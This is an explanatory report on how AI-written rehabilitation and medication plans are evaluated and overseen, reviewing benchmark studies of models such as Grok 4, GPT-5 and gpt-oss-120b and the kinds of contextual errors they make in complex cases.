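# Professional oversight of AI-generated clinical and rehabilitation advice for complex cases

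## What is AI-generated clinical and rehabilitation advice, and what makes a case complex?

AI-generated clinical and rehabilitation advice ("AI advice") is any recommendation about a person's treatment, rehabilitation or work that an artificial intelligence system produces, whoever asked for it. It includes a draft exercise programme generated for a physiotherapist and a chatbot's answer to someone who asks whether to go back to work with a sore back. Much of this advice comes as a rehabilitation plan, which is a written set of goals, treatments and criteria for progressing, meant to restore a person's functioning. Some comes as a return-to-work plan, which is a written schedule of the hours, duties, restrictions and supports by which a person resumes work after illness or injury.

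Most systems that draft such plans today are large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and write answers, summaries and plans in response to written instructions. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022.

### How a language model writes a plan

ChatGPT generates text from patterns learned from very large datasets, as *Artificial Intelligence in Speech–Language Pathology Practice and Education* explains. During training, software adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Further training on sample answers and human ratings makes it more likely to follow instructions.

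Suppose a physiotherapist asks a language model for a twelve-week programme after knee ligament surgery. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the request and the text generated so far. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the plan is complete. After "three sets of", for example, "ten" gets a high probability because so many exercise sheets use that phrase. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different plans.

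These tools work from what somebody has typed, attached or connected. Some products also search guidelines or the patient's record and add passages to the request, but nobody examines the patient. *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy* contrasts this with usual planning, in which a clinician assesses the person thoroughly and then repeatedly adjusts the programme as the person responds.

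Older clinical software works differently from an LLM. In rule-based decision support, experts write rules such as "if the patient takes warfarin and someone prescribes ibuprofen, show a warning". A reviewer can trace every alert to its rule, but the software gives no warning where nobody has written one. Statistical prediction uses records of past patients to produce a number, such as a 35% chance that a person will still be off work in three months. Researchers can check that number against what happens, since about 35 of every 100 people with that score should still be off work at three months. Someone still has to decide what to do about the prediction. An LLM will write a whole plan in response to almost any request, and there is no single rule or score behind the plan for a reviewer to inspect. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (Cha, 2026), a review of the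 research literature, makes the same distinction and excludes studies of rule-based and conventional machine-learning systems.

### Four routes by which the advice arrives

Who checks AI advice depends largely on how it reaches the patient.

A clinician may use an AI system as a tool, reading its draft before the patient sees anything. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action*, guidance from the UK's Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (CSP), gives generating exercise plans as an example, and a statement from the Australian Physiotherapy Association (APA, 2026) includes clinical decision support among the growing uses. Clancy, Pletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation*, surveyed US rehabilitation professionals in April and May 2025. Of those who used generative AI, 92% held themselves fully responsible for its accuracy, but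 only 14.5% said they always indicate when they have used it. The patient, or a colleague who takes over the case, may therefore not know that AI wrote the first draft.

A health service may instead run a system that patients use directly. In England, Healthwatch's *NHS physiotherapy* (2026) describes services that rely more on digital triage, apps and telephone-first support as demand rises, although not all of these tools involve AI. CSP's guidance also addresses managers who are considering buying an "AI physiotherapy" product. How the advice is checked depends on how the system is designed. A physiotherapist may approve every programme before patients receive it, or may see only the patients whom the software flags. The service may also send plans out without any professional review and check a sample afterwards. Passing a patient from the software to a professional for a full assessment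 is usually called escalation.

Insurers and employers can have their own systems. An insurer's software might recommend how many treatment sessions to fund or when a claimant should be fit for work. A claims handler with no clinical training may be the first to read that recommendation, and the treating clinician may see only the resulting decision. An employer's system can be more modest. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes a Japanese study of a workplace chatbot, run on the messaging app LINE, for neck, shoulder and low back pain.

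Finally, patients can ask a public chatbot, and nobody checks the answer before they read it. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in a poll of February and March 2026 that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year followed up with a doctor or other provider. This figure may overstate how often a professional checked the advice, since a person can see a doctor without mentioning what the chatbot wrote. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, about one in five had used AI for physical health advice and had not followed up.

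### How many people use it

Of the 264 professionals in the main analysis by Clancy and colleagues, 41.7% used generative AI in their clinical work at least some of the time. The share was similar among occupational therapists (58 of 136) and physical therapists (32 of 79). Only 8% of the whole sample used it most or all of the time. When users described their use in their own words, 27% mentioned treatment planning. Patient-care tasks as a group were slightly more common than administrative ones, although Clancy and colleagues describe the use as mainly administrative in the paper's highlights. The team recruited through professional networks and social media, and more than 70% of respondents worked in the Northeast, so 41.7% is at best a rough estimate of the national share.

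Figures from elsewhere are older or smaller. *Knowledge, use and perceptions of artificial intelligence Chatbots among Italian physiotherapists* (Deodato, Sabot and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of members of the Italian physiotherapy association, conducted between March and July 2024. Of the 15% who responded, 33.1% had ever used a chatbot in practice, and 12.8% had used one to look for ways of treating a patient's problems. *Occupational therapists' perceptions of artificial intelligence* (del Rio, Nelson and Hitch, 2026) found that over half of 53 occupational therapists in one Melbourne health service used some AI platform, a category that included voice assistants such as Siri. They rated their own knowledge of AI between poor and fair. These surveys covered different professions and used different questions, so the differences between their results don't show a trend. More data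 should come from the UK, where the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates physiotherapists and occupational therapists, began surveying a selection of its registrants in August 2026, according to the Society of Radiographers' *HCPC launches survey into use of AI in health and care system* (2026).

Evidence on public use is better, at least for the United States. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. 22% use them for information about treatments, and 15% use them to decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF found a similar total of 32% over the past year, with 19% using AI to understand or compare treatments for a physical problem. Use is growing quickly. In a second KFF poll (2026), conducted in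 May, 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

Difficulty getting care explains part of this. In the earlier poll, 19% of those who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. For these people, a chatbot may be replacing a professional's assessment. Neither Pew nor KFF reports a separate figure for rehabilitation, so the number of people who follow an exercise programme from a chatbot is unknown.

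### What makes a case complex

Rehabilitation has a standard vocabulary for describing a person's situation, the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), which the World Health Organization adopted in 2001. It covers body functions and structures, such as joint movement, pain or memory. Activities are the tasks a person carries out, such as climbing stairs or lifting a box. Participation means involvement in life situations, including holding a job and looking after a family. The ICF also includes contextual factors, which are either environmental or personal. Environmental factors include the stairs, available equipment, help from relatives and the employer's policies. Personal factors include age, habits, beliefs and work history.

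The ICF also distinguishes capacity (what a person can do in a standard setting) from performance (what they do in their actual surroundings). It names personal factors but, unlike its other components, gives them no codes. A record made only of ICF codes therefore could not include a patient's fear of falling again as part of that patient's outlook.

A case is complex when several conditions, treatments, or personal and workplace circumstances interact, so that no single protocol is enough to decide what to do. The interaction matters more than the number of factors. For example, someone with hay fever, mild asthma and a sprained wrist has three diagnoses, but the wrist can still be treated by following the protocol for a sprain.

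The first of two invented patients is a healthy 28-year-old office worker who sprains her ankle playing football. She sits at work and her building has a lift. A standard course of early movement, strengthening and balance practice suits her, and few other facts about her life would change it.

The other patient is a 59-year-old hospital cleaner, eight weeks after a knee replacement. He injects insulin for diabetes, which has dulled the feeling in his feet, and takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. He lives on the third floor without a lift, and since his wife's stroke he has helped her out of her chair several times a day. His employer can offer him only night shifts. The knee protocol steadily increases load, but he already loads the knee when he lifts his wife, and nobody has measured by how much. Balance practice would help him, but he cannot feel the floor properly, and a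 fall on blood thinners could be serious. Night work would change when he eats and sleeps, and therefore his insulin schedule. Nearly every item on this list has a guideline, but following each separately would not produce a workable plan.

### Contextual error and professional oversight

A contextual error is advice that is sound in general but wrong for a particular person because it ignores a relevant circumstance. A plan that told the cleaner to practise standing on one leg barefoot would contain one. Such errors are harder to find than a wrong drug dose, which anyone can check in a reference book. A reader who compared the barefoot exercise with a guideline on knee rehabilitation might see nothing wrong unless they also knew about the cleaner's feet.

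Professional oversight means that a qualified person can check, change or stop AI advice and is responsible for the result. It includes several kinds of work, which differ in the problems they can detect.

Approving a plan means reading the draft and deciding whether to release it. Review before release requires a professional to approve each piece of advice before it reaches the patient. The approver sees only the plan and the patient's record. If nobody recorded that the patient has numb feet, the approver will probably approve a plan that includes barefoot exercise. Approvers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

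When professionals assess a patient themselves, they take a history, examine the patient, watch them move and ask about home and work. This can reveal facts that were in neither the record nor the request to the AI system. It takes far more time than reading a draft, and services often hope to save that time by using AI.

In an audit, reviewers search a sample of the system's past advice, or a log of when clinicians overrode it, for patterns such as a repeated failure to mention falls. The audit may lead a service to correct or withdraw the system, but it comes too late for a patient who has already followed a bad plan.

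"A clinician is in the loop" could mean any of these. Cha argues that services should document oversight as a repeatable procedure, recording who reviews, their qualifications, when they review, what they must verify, on what grounds they may override the system, how they settle disagreements and who is responsible for the final decision.

### What the rehabilitation research covers

Cha's August 2026 article is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have examined without pooling their results. Cha and a second reviewer, an experienced occupational therapist, screened 1,526 records from five databases and kept 43 publications from 42 studies. All but five of the publications date from 2025 or 2026.

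Of the 42 studies, 13 examine clinical reasoning and decision support, ten examine education for students and trainees, and nine examine writing rehabilitation plans and exercise prescriptions. Six check whether AI answers agree with clinical guidelines. Two deal with adaptive feedback during rehabilitation, and two with assessment, such as assessing posture from photographs. Fifteen of the 42 studies concern musculoskeletal, sports or spinal problems, and 40 tested a model from OpenAI's GPT family.

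Thirty-one of the 43 publications are descriptive or benchmarking studies, in which researchers typically give a model written cases or questions and rate its responses. Only one study measured what happened to a patient, and it was a single case report in which a therapist delivered the treatment. Eleven studies assessed safety or clinical appropriateness, and eight assessed how well a plan fit the individual or real conditions. These publications therefore provide little evidence on whether patients recover better with AI-generated plans, which is a separate question from how good the plans are.

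The review also includes little on the cases that need the most judgement. The planning studies include multimorbidity as a setting, but Cha lists no return-to-work setting. The search terms were broad enough to catch a study that described itself as vocational rehabilitation, but they could have missed work published in occupational medicine or insurance journals without the word "rehabilitation".

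The inclusion criteria leave other gaps. Cha excluded 16 full-text reports because they dealt only with patient education or general information, a category that would include many studies of public chatbots. The criteria also excluded administrative and commercial systems with no link to rehabilitation decisions. The evidence is therefore mainly about tools that clinicians use, and much less about advice patients get for themselves or recommendations from insurers' software.

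The review's evidence also lags behind the technology because the review included only peer-reviewed papers. The newest models that Cha names, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, came out in 2025 and already have successors. Ten of the 43 publications did not identify the exact model or version, and only eight reported when the researchers queried it. For the rest, a reader cannot be sure which version of a frequently updated product produced the answers.

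## How good are treatment and rehabilitation plans written by AI?

Researchers usually test AI-written plans on paper, by having experienced clinicians score them, sometimes alongside a clinician's plan. In one test, the best models of August 2025 scored well above published expert plans. In other studies, scores depended heavily on the case, the model and what the raters judged. Most of this work concerns exercise and therapy programmes, but separate studies have tested medication reviews in the NHS and advice in occupational medicine.

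### A comparison with expert plans

*Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine* (Cao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with expert clinicians on 48 real cases. The cases came from a series of Chinese casebooks published in 2025, with eight each from neurological, orthopaedic, cancer, pelvic floor, swallowing and visceral (internal organ) rehabilitation. On 10 August 2025, the team gave every case, once in Chinese and once in English, to Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4. They instructed each model to act as a senior rehabilitation physician and to write goals and treatments using only the facts in the case. They then compared the models' plans with the treatment plans printed in the casebooks.

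Six raters with doctorates in rehabilitation, four working in Chinese and two in English, scored the six plans for each case from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They did not know who or what had written each plan, and the software shuffled the order every time. Scientific rigour counted for 40% of the total score, clinical applicability and safety for 30%, individualisation for 20% and clarity for 10%.

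| Source of the plan | Total | Applicability and safety | Scientific rigour | Individualisation | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4.31 | 4.46 | 4.22 | 4.32 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.14 | 4.22 | 4.09 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| GPT-5 | 3.78 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 3.76 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.69 | 3.79 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Casebook experts | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.50 | 3.54 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.38 |

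Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 beat the expert plans in both English and Chinese, while DeepSeek-R1 beat them only in Chinese. The expert plans beat Claude Opus 4's in English but did not differ significantly from them in Chinese. The leading models were also more consistent, with about 80% of their plans scoring 4 or higher, compared with fewer than 40% of the expert plans.

The experts' plans scored lowest on individualisation, just behind those of Claude Opus 4. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because experts might be expected to be better than a model at fitting a plan to the patient. Raters judged individualisation by whether a plan took account of details such as the patient's age, other illnesses and level of function, and the team had selected cases that recorded these details. The result suggests that a good model uses the relevant facts when somebody has already collected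 and recorded them.

A health service would most want to know the rate of unsafe plans. Cao and colleagues defined a score of 2 or lower for applicability and safety as a significant clinical error, meaning a contraindicated treatment or an omission serious enough to endanger the patient. They report mean scores on this dimension, but not how many plans scored 2 or lower. The mean can be high even if a few plans are dangerous. For example, Grok 4's mean would still be 4.46 if one rating in twenty were a 2 and the rest averaged 4.59.

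### Cases in which the expert plans scored higher

The team also asked a second panel of senior rehabilitation physicians to review 12 cases in which the expert plan had outscored Grok 4's and explain the difference. One patient was recovering from a heart transplant. The expert plan began in intensive care, before the patient came off the ventilator, and continued to follow-up visits three and six months after discharge. Grok 4's plan covered the hospital stay competently but left out sternal precautions, the limits on arm movement and lifting that protect the breastbone while it heals.

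Another patient had cancer, paralysis on one side and severe emotional distress. Both plans included psychological care, but the expert put it first, while Grok 4 listed it alongside the other therapies. The panel took the expert's ordering to mean that physical rehabilitation would achieve little until the patient was more stable. For a stroke patient who owned a fruit shop, the expert built the cognitive exercises around stocking, arranging and selling fruit. Grok 4 suggested picture recall and number sequences.

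In several of these cases, Grok 4 included suitable therapies but did not specify their order or how one stage should lead to the next. This weakness matters most in complex cases, where patients must divide limited time and strength among several treatments.

The panel's explanations are weaker evidence than the blinded scores because the panel compared the plans side by side to find out why the expert plan had won. A similar comparison of the cases that Grok 4 won might have produced an equally persuasive list of things the experts had missed. It is also unclear from the article whether these 12 cases were all the ones the experts won or only a selection.

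### How far the comparison can be trusted

Cao and colleagues started with 194 cases and kept those with complete patient information and a detailed treatment plan. They excluded any case in which the main decisions relied heavily on scans or particular laboratory results. These criteria are sensible for comparing written plans, but they remove much of what makes ordinary practice difficult. Clinicians often have to work with an incomplete history, or with a scan that doesn't match the patient's pain. The researchers accept that their results may overestimate how well the models would do with such patients.

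The expert plans' score is also hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues describe these plans as an idealised standard, above routine practice, because they came from authoritative, peer-reviewed texts. Yet the raters gave them 3.56, about midway between "fair" and "good". One possible reason is that the casebook authors were describing treatment for readers, while the models were prompted for a structured plan, which is close to what the raters were scoring. An expert may have treated the patient well but described the treatment only briefly. Clinicians did not write new plans from the same prompt, so the study can't separate better planning from fuller writing.

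Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models compared, also prepared the case summaries, reformatted the expert plans and translated both into English, which may have given it an advantage. The team checked every item by hand and removed phrasing typical of Gemini. Grok 4 still ranked first, so any such advantage probably did not decide the ranking.

Blinding may have been imperfect in the Chinese group. Expert plans more often included acupuncture or other traditional Chinese medicine, which the prompt had not requested, and a rater who noticed this might have guessed that a person wrote the plan. The casebooks may also have been in some models' training data. The team asked the models to continue passages from a fifth of the cases, and none reproduced the original wording. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, though a model can learn from a text without memorizing its wording.

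Disagreement between the raters is a more serious problem, especially on individualisation. The team measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they hardly agree. The correlation for the total score across all six raters was 0.75, which is good. For individualisation, it was 0.60 in the Chinese group and only 0.27 in the English group.

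Cao and colleagues give a second statistic, Kendall's W, as evidence that the two English raters ranked the plans consistently. It was 0.69 for the total score and 0.57 for individualisation. These values make the agreement look stronger than it was, because with two raters W = (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their rankings, so completely unrelated rankings would still give a W of 0.5. A W of 0.69 means a correlation of 0.38, and a W of 0.57 means a correlation of 0.14. The two qualified raters therefore barely agreed on which plans suited the patient best. Random disagreement alone would not give Grok 4 a lead of 0.8 points on individualisation, but it makes it harder to know what the raters were rewarding.

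### Five sports injuries and a fixed six-week plan

Scores varied far more from case to case in *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*. In March 2026, researchers asked GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5, to write a six-week programme for each of five invented recreational athletes. Two sports physiotherapists with more than 20 years' experience scored the programmes from 1 to 5 on accuracy, exercise selection, progression and clinical applicability.

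Both raters gave the programme for a healed collarbone fracture full marks on everything, for an average of 5.00. The averages were 4.38 for rotator cuff tendinopathy (a painful shoulder tendon), 4.25 for a slipped disc in the lower back and 3.75 for a hamstring strain. The programme for a reconstructed knee ligament averaged only 1.88.

The knee patient was a 22-year-old basketball player, eight weeks after surgeons had rebuilt her anterior cruciate ligament with a graft from her hamstring. The programme did not mention protecting the graft, for example by avoiding early open-chain quadriceps exercises, in which the foot moves freely while the thigh muscle straightens the knee. It gave too little attention to balance and control of movement. It moved her from one phase to the next by date, with no objective tests such as a single-leg hop or a strength measurement. It placed return to sport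 at the end of the six weeks, without warning that a safe return usually takes 6 to 12 months or longer after surgery. One rater thought the exercises were unsafe as written and gave them 1 for exercise selection, while the other gave them 3.

The programmes' fixed six-week length makes it hard to tell whether GPT-4.1 could handle simple cases but not complicated ones. Six weeks is a natural block of rehabilitation for a healed collarbone, but for the knee it covers only weeks 8 to 14 of a recovery that may take a year. The knee programme's low score could come from the harder clinical problem, from a time limit that suited the case badly, or from both. The raters also did not know that the prompt had set the limit, so they may have marked the programme down for a length that the researchers had chosen.

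The missing graft precautions are harder to excuse, since they belong in any programme for that period. A physiotherapist given the same request would probably have pointed out that six weeks was too short to get the player back on court, but GPT-4.1 filled in the timetable without comment. However, the team generated only one programme per case, and a second might have been better or worse.

None of these patients was a complex case. The basketball player was young, with one injury and no other illness. The researchers describe the five scenarios as probably a favourable test. They also had no clinician-written programmes for comparison, so it is unknown how the two raters would have scored a colleague's work.

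### Agreement with physiotherapists

Another approach is to compare a model's recommendations with those of clinicians. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Personalized Rehabilitation Programs* (Gürses, Özüdoğru and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 40 patients with knee osteoarthritis between August and October 2024. Three physiotherapists agreed on a three-phase programme for each patient. The researchers gave the same patient data to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, with prompts in Turkish, and recorded which of 50 elements appeared in each programme.

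The reported agreement with the physiotherapists was 74% for ChatGPT-4o and 70% for Gemini Advanced. These figures are based on totals across all 40 patients, not on a comparison of each patient's programmes. For each programme element, the team counted how many patients received it from the physiotherapists and how many from the model. They counted the element as agreement if the two totals did not differ significantly. If the physiotherapists prescribed balance exercises for 20 patients and the model prescribed them for the other 20, the element would count as agreement, even though the model had disagreed with the physiotherapists about every patient.

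The threshold for agreement was also generous. In the second phase, the physiotherapists prescribed hip abduction and hamstring exercises for 70% of patients, while Gemini Advanced prescribed them for 47.5%. The team counted this as agreement because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The team also recorded whether each programme specified sets and frequency, which does not show that the amounts were right.

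The physiotherapists included hip mobilisation in the first phase for 85% of patients, compared with 27.5% for ChatGPT-4o and 20% for Gemini Advanced. They included hip stabilisation in the second phase for 92.5%, compared with 30% for ChatGPT-4o and 22.5% for Gemini Advanced. Gürses and colleagues suggest that the models' plans focused on the painful joint and gave too little weight to the hip's role in rehabilitation. ChatGPT-4o also recommended therapeutic ultrasound in the first phase for 52.5% of patients and Gemini Advanced for 82.5%, compared with 5% for the physiotherapists.

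When a model disagreed with the physiotherapists, it was not always wrong. The physiotherapists continued electrical stimulation for pain into the second phase for 92.5% of patients, and neither model did so for more than 20%. Only evidence from patients could show which approach was better, but the agreement score uses the physiotherapists' choices as the correct answers. The cases were also fairly uncomplicated, since the study excluded people with systemic diseases, previous knee surgery or neurological conditions affecting the legs.

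### The quality of the written information

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Generating Physical Exercise Rehabilitation Programs*, generating 1,476 answers about low back, neck and shoulder pain and about hip and knee osteoarthritis. The answers were based on common questions from Google, diagnoses, or the records of 50 patients. The article appeared in August 2026, but the models tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku) all date from 2024 or earlier. Its main text does not give the date of the queries.

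Five clinicians scored 123 of the answers, all from GPT-4. The mean score was 50.48 on a scale from 16 to 80, on the border between "fair" and "good". The strictest clinician's mean was 40.89, and the most generous clinician's was 55.60. The article's abstract gives the same figure, 55.60, as the mean for all 1,476 answers.

GPT-4o graded all the answers. On the 123 that the clinicians had also scored, its mean was 55.82, about five points higher than theirs. A model's grades are easy to collect, but here they would have made the plans look better than the clinicians thought they were.

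The DISCERN scale measures the quality of written information about treatment. Its criteria include whether a text has clear aims, names its sources and describes the benefits and risks of each treatment. It does not test whether an exercise is correct or safe, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The clinicians also had no access to patient details while scoring, so they could not have noticed if a plan had ignored somebody's heart disease. The answers based on patient records scored highest, but this cannot show that the plans suited the patients. The article also describes the answers as free of significant errors, but a DISCERN score cannot support that claim.

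Most answers were harder to read than US guidance recommends for patient information. People who use a public chatbot without a clinician may have nobody to explain a difficult plan to them.

Medical knowledge does not guarantee a good plan. *Tests of large language models' medical competence and application* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten models, released between October 2024 and June 2025, on 200 questions from a Chinese examination for rehabilitation therapists. All ten passed, scoring between 78.5% and 93.5% against a pass mark of 60%. The best five then analysed two real cases, a slipped disc in the lower back and a compressed nerve in the neck. Five senior clinicians gave them relatively high marks for understanding the case and for diagnosis, but lower marks for the accuracy and safety of the treatment plan and for following guidelines.

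Liu and colleagues concluded that the treatment plans were not reliable enough to guide care directly. Cao and colleagues' findings were more favourable. Their two leading models, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got their highest marks for applicability and safety, but Liu and colleagues did not test either one. Liu's study also used only two cases, so its result is a weak guide to how the models would perform on others.

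### Trials with patients

A brief search found no completed trial that measured recovery in patients who followed plans written by a language model. Existing trials of AI in exercise therapy mostly seem to test software that guides people through their exercises.

*Comparative Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Telerehabilitation, Telerehabilitation, In-Person Care, and Usual Care*, a 2026 meta-analysis on chronic low back pain, includes two randomised trials of AI-assisted telerehabilitation. In one, 18 patients exercised for four weeks with guidance from an app, while 16 did the same exercises after watching a training video. The trial could therefore test whether the guidance helped, but not whether AI can choose exercises well. The other trial compared 50 patients who used a platform called Dr AI with 50 who attended a physiotherapy clinic.

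A randomised trial from 2025, *Effects of a Computer Vision–Based Exercise Application for People With Knee Osteoarthritis*, compared 24 people who used an exercise app that analyses camera images with 17 controls. After six weeks, scores for difficulty with physical function had fallen by 7.1 points in the app group and 6.1 in the control group. The trial reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it is only about one point, and pain did not differ between the groups. The results table is also inconsistent, because it gives p = 0.42 for the control group's improvement beside a confidence interval that clearly excludes zero.

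Gürses and colleagues cite one planned trial that addresses this question more directly. Its 2024 design paper describes exercise therapy assisted by ChatGPT-4 and wearable devices for people with both osteoarthritis and sarcopenia, a loss of muscle common in old age. The trial is unusual in this field because its patients have two conditions that affect each other. It is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new approach is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin.

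### What a rating can and cannot show

A rating can show whether a plan is clear, uses the facts in the case, and leaves out something a knowledgeable reader expects. For example, a physiotherapist could spot the missing graft precautions without meeting the patient. Ratings can also compare models fairly if the same people score them under the same conditions. Such ratings are useful to a clinician who wants a first draft and intends to check it.

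Small sets of ratings can easily miss rare but dangerous mistakes. Suppose a model wrote safe plans for all 48 cases in a study. The true rate of unsafe plans could still be as high as about 6%, using a 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a service that issued 1,000 plans a month would send out about 60 unsafe ones. To be similarly confident that the rate was below 1%, researchers would need about 300 cases without an unsafe plan, and the patients in those cases would have to resemble the service's own.

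Ratings also cover only the first draft of a plan, before treatment starts, so they cannot measure the effect of later changes. A patient may find an exercise too painful, misunderstand it or stop doing it after a week, and a good clinician changes the plan in response. With weekly adjustments, a modest plan could work better than an excellent plan left unchanged.

Raters also rely on the same case description as the model. If a summary of the hospital cleaner's case left out that he lifts his wife from her chair, raters could give full marks for individualisation to a plan that overloads his knee.

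## Why do AI plans miss the circumstances of a particular patient?

An AI plan can miss a patient's circumstances because the model never received the relevant fact, or because it received the fact and did not use it. Fuller records and better questions can only help when the fact is missing. A study of medication reviews in the NHS found errors of both kinds and gave enough detail about individual patients to show what caused many of the errors.

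### A test on NHS patient records

In a structured medication review, a clinician goes through everything a patient takes and looks for drugs that are unsafe, unnecessary or missing. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave this task to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025 that organisations can run on their own computers. For each patient, the model received a dated list of coded health record entries, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. It had to report any safety problems and propose an action, without access to a drug reference or clinical guidelines.

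The records came from Cheshire and Merseyside. The team chose 300 patients to cover a wide range of complexity and risk. One hundred met at least one rule for hazardous prescribing, and another hundred were similar patients who met none. The last hundred also met none, and the model had flagged half of them. The team dropped 23 patients because of problems with their data. An experienced clinician reviewed the other 277 in October and November 2025, with the model's answers on the screen.

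The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients. The model flagged all 206, but it also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who needed no action. It was much worse at identifying exactly what was wrong and what to do about it. It got the full list of problems right for 121 of the 206 patients and proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121, so only 34% of the reviews of patients with a problem were fully correct. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, 130 of the 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct.

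The perfect detection rate is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answers before forming an independent view, which makes agreement more likely. The researchers also ran the model ten times on each patient. When the model had originally flagged a patient, it did so again in 96.4% of the repeat runs, so a second run would probably have missed about seven of the 206. Patients it had originally cleared stayed clear in only 62.9% of repeats. A service that ran the software once per patient would therefore get partly different warnings each time.

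### Five patterns of failure

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures across 148 patients. Of these, 25 were factual errors and 153 were failures to apply medical knowledge to the patient's situation.

In 51 cases, the model was overconfident when the information was uncertain. For example, a 32-year-old woman's record showed a pregnancy five months earlier and a continuing prescription for the combined contraceptive pill. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately. She might no longer have been pregnant, so the right first step was to check whether she was.

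Another 49 failures came from applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. In one case, an 80-year-old woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model treated each as an omission and recommended restarting all four. Each recommendation looks reasonable based on her diagnoses alone, and restarting the drugs might have been right for a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician considered the withdrawal appropriate for someone nearing the end of her life.

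Thirty failures involved how care works in the UK. In one case, a 56-year-old woman took perindopril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet every morning. The model flagged the two prescriptions as a duplicate and recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

Several of the 25 factual errors were about what a medicine contains. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. The model described it as containing the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel for one patient, as a calcium channel blocker for another and as an opioid for a third. Checking the name against a drug database would have prevented all three mistakes.

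In the remaining 23 cases, the model recommended an unsafe way to reach a sensible goal, which the paper calls "process blindness". One severely obese woman was taking a combined contraceptive pill, which the model warned would be less effective for her. It recommended that she stop the pill before discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

The six-to-one ratio depends on how the researchers defined these categories. Nine of the 51 overconfidence cases were safety problems that the model missed, such as a missing folic acid prescription for a patient on methotrexate. These look more like gaps in knowledge or thoroughness than misjudgements of context. Normand and colleagues attribute the 30 failures about UK practice to a gap in the model's basic knowledge. Counting both groups as knowledge errors would leave 114 contextual failures and 64 knowledge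 errors, a ratio of less than two to one. Most failures would still be contextual, but better reference material might help more than the published ratio suggests.

### How serious the errors were

An experienced clinician judged how much harm the flawed recommendations would probably have caused if someone had followed them without checking. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5%, and moderate harm, meaning that the patient would need further treatment or suffer permanent harm, in 7.5%. One recommendation could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death.

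These percentages fit a total of 147 cases rather than 178, so they probably count each patient once. If so, about 12 of the 277 patients (4%) could have suffered moderate or severe harm. The team deliberately included many high-risk patients, so the rate in an ordinary GP practice might well be lower.

The potentially severe case was a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. She had recently been taking verapamil, which can make heart failure worse, and the model recommended stopping it immediately. However, she was taking it to control her heart rate, so she needed a safer replacement and probably a specialist's advice before stopping it.

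The researchers' prompt may have contributed to this error. It gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a correct recommendation for a different drug combination, and it ruled out vague advice and specialist referrals that did not specify what needed to happen. Normand and colleagues wanted to prevent the model from simply telling everyone to seek medical advice, but they accept that pushing for decisive action may have caused some of the overconfident answers.

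A single clinician reviewed all 277 patients, so the study cannot show how often a second clinician would have agreed. This matters most for frail patients, for whom experienced clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a preventive drug is still worth taking.

### Complex patients and other models

The model did worse with more complex patients. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1 on identifying the correct problems and actions. The mean score was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions.

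These three measures together explained only 10% of the variation in scores. A service that sent everyone on 15 or more medicines to a pharmacist, and relied on the model for the rest, would still miss many of the model's errors. Complexity may depend more on how a patient's circumstances interact than on how many there are, which would explain the weak relationship. Random differences between runs would also weaken it, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

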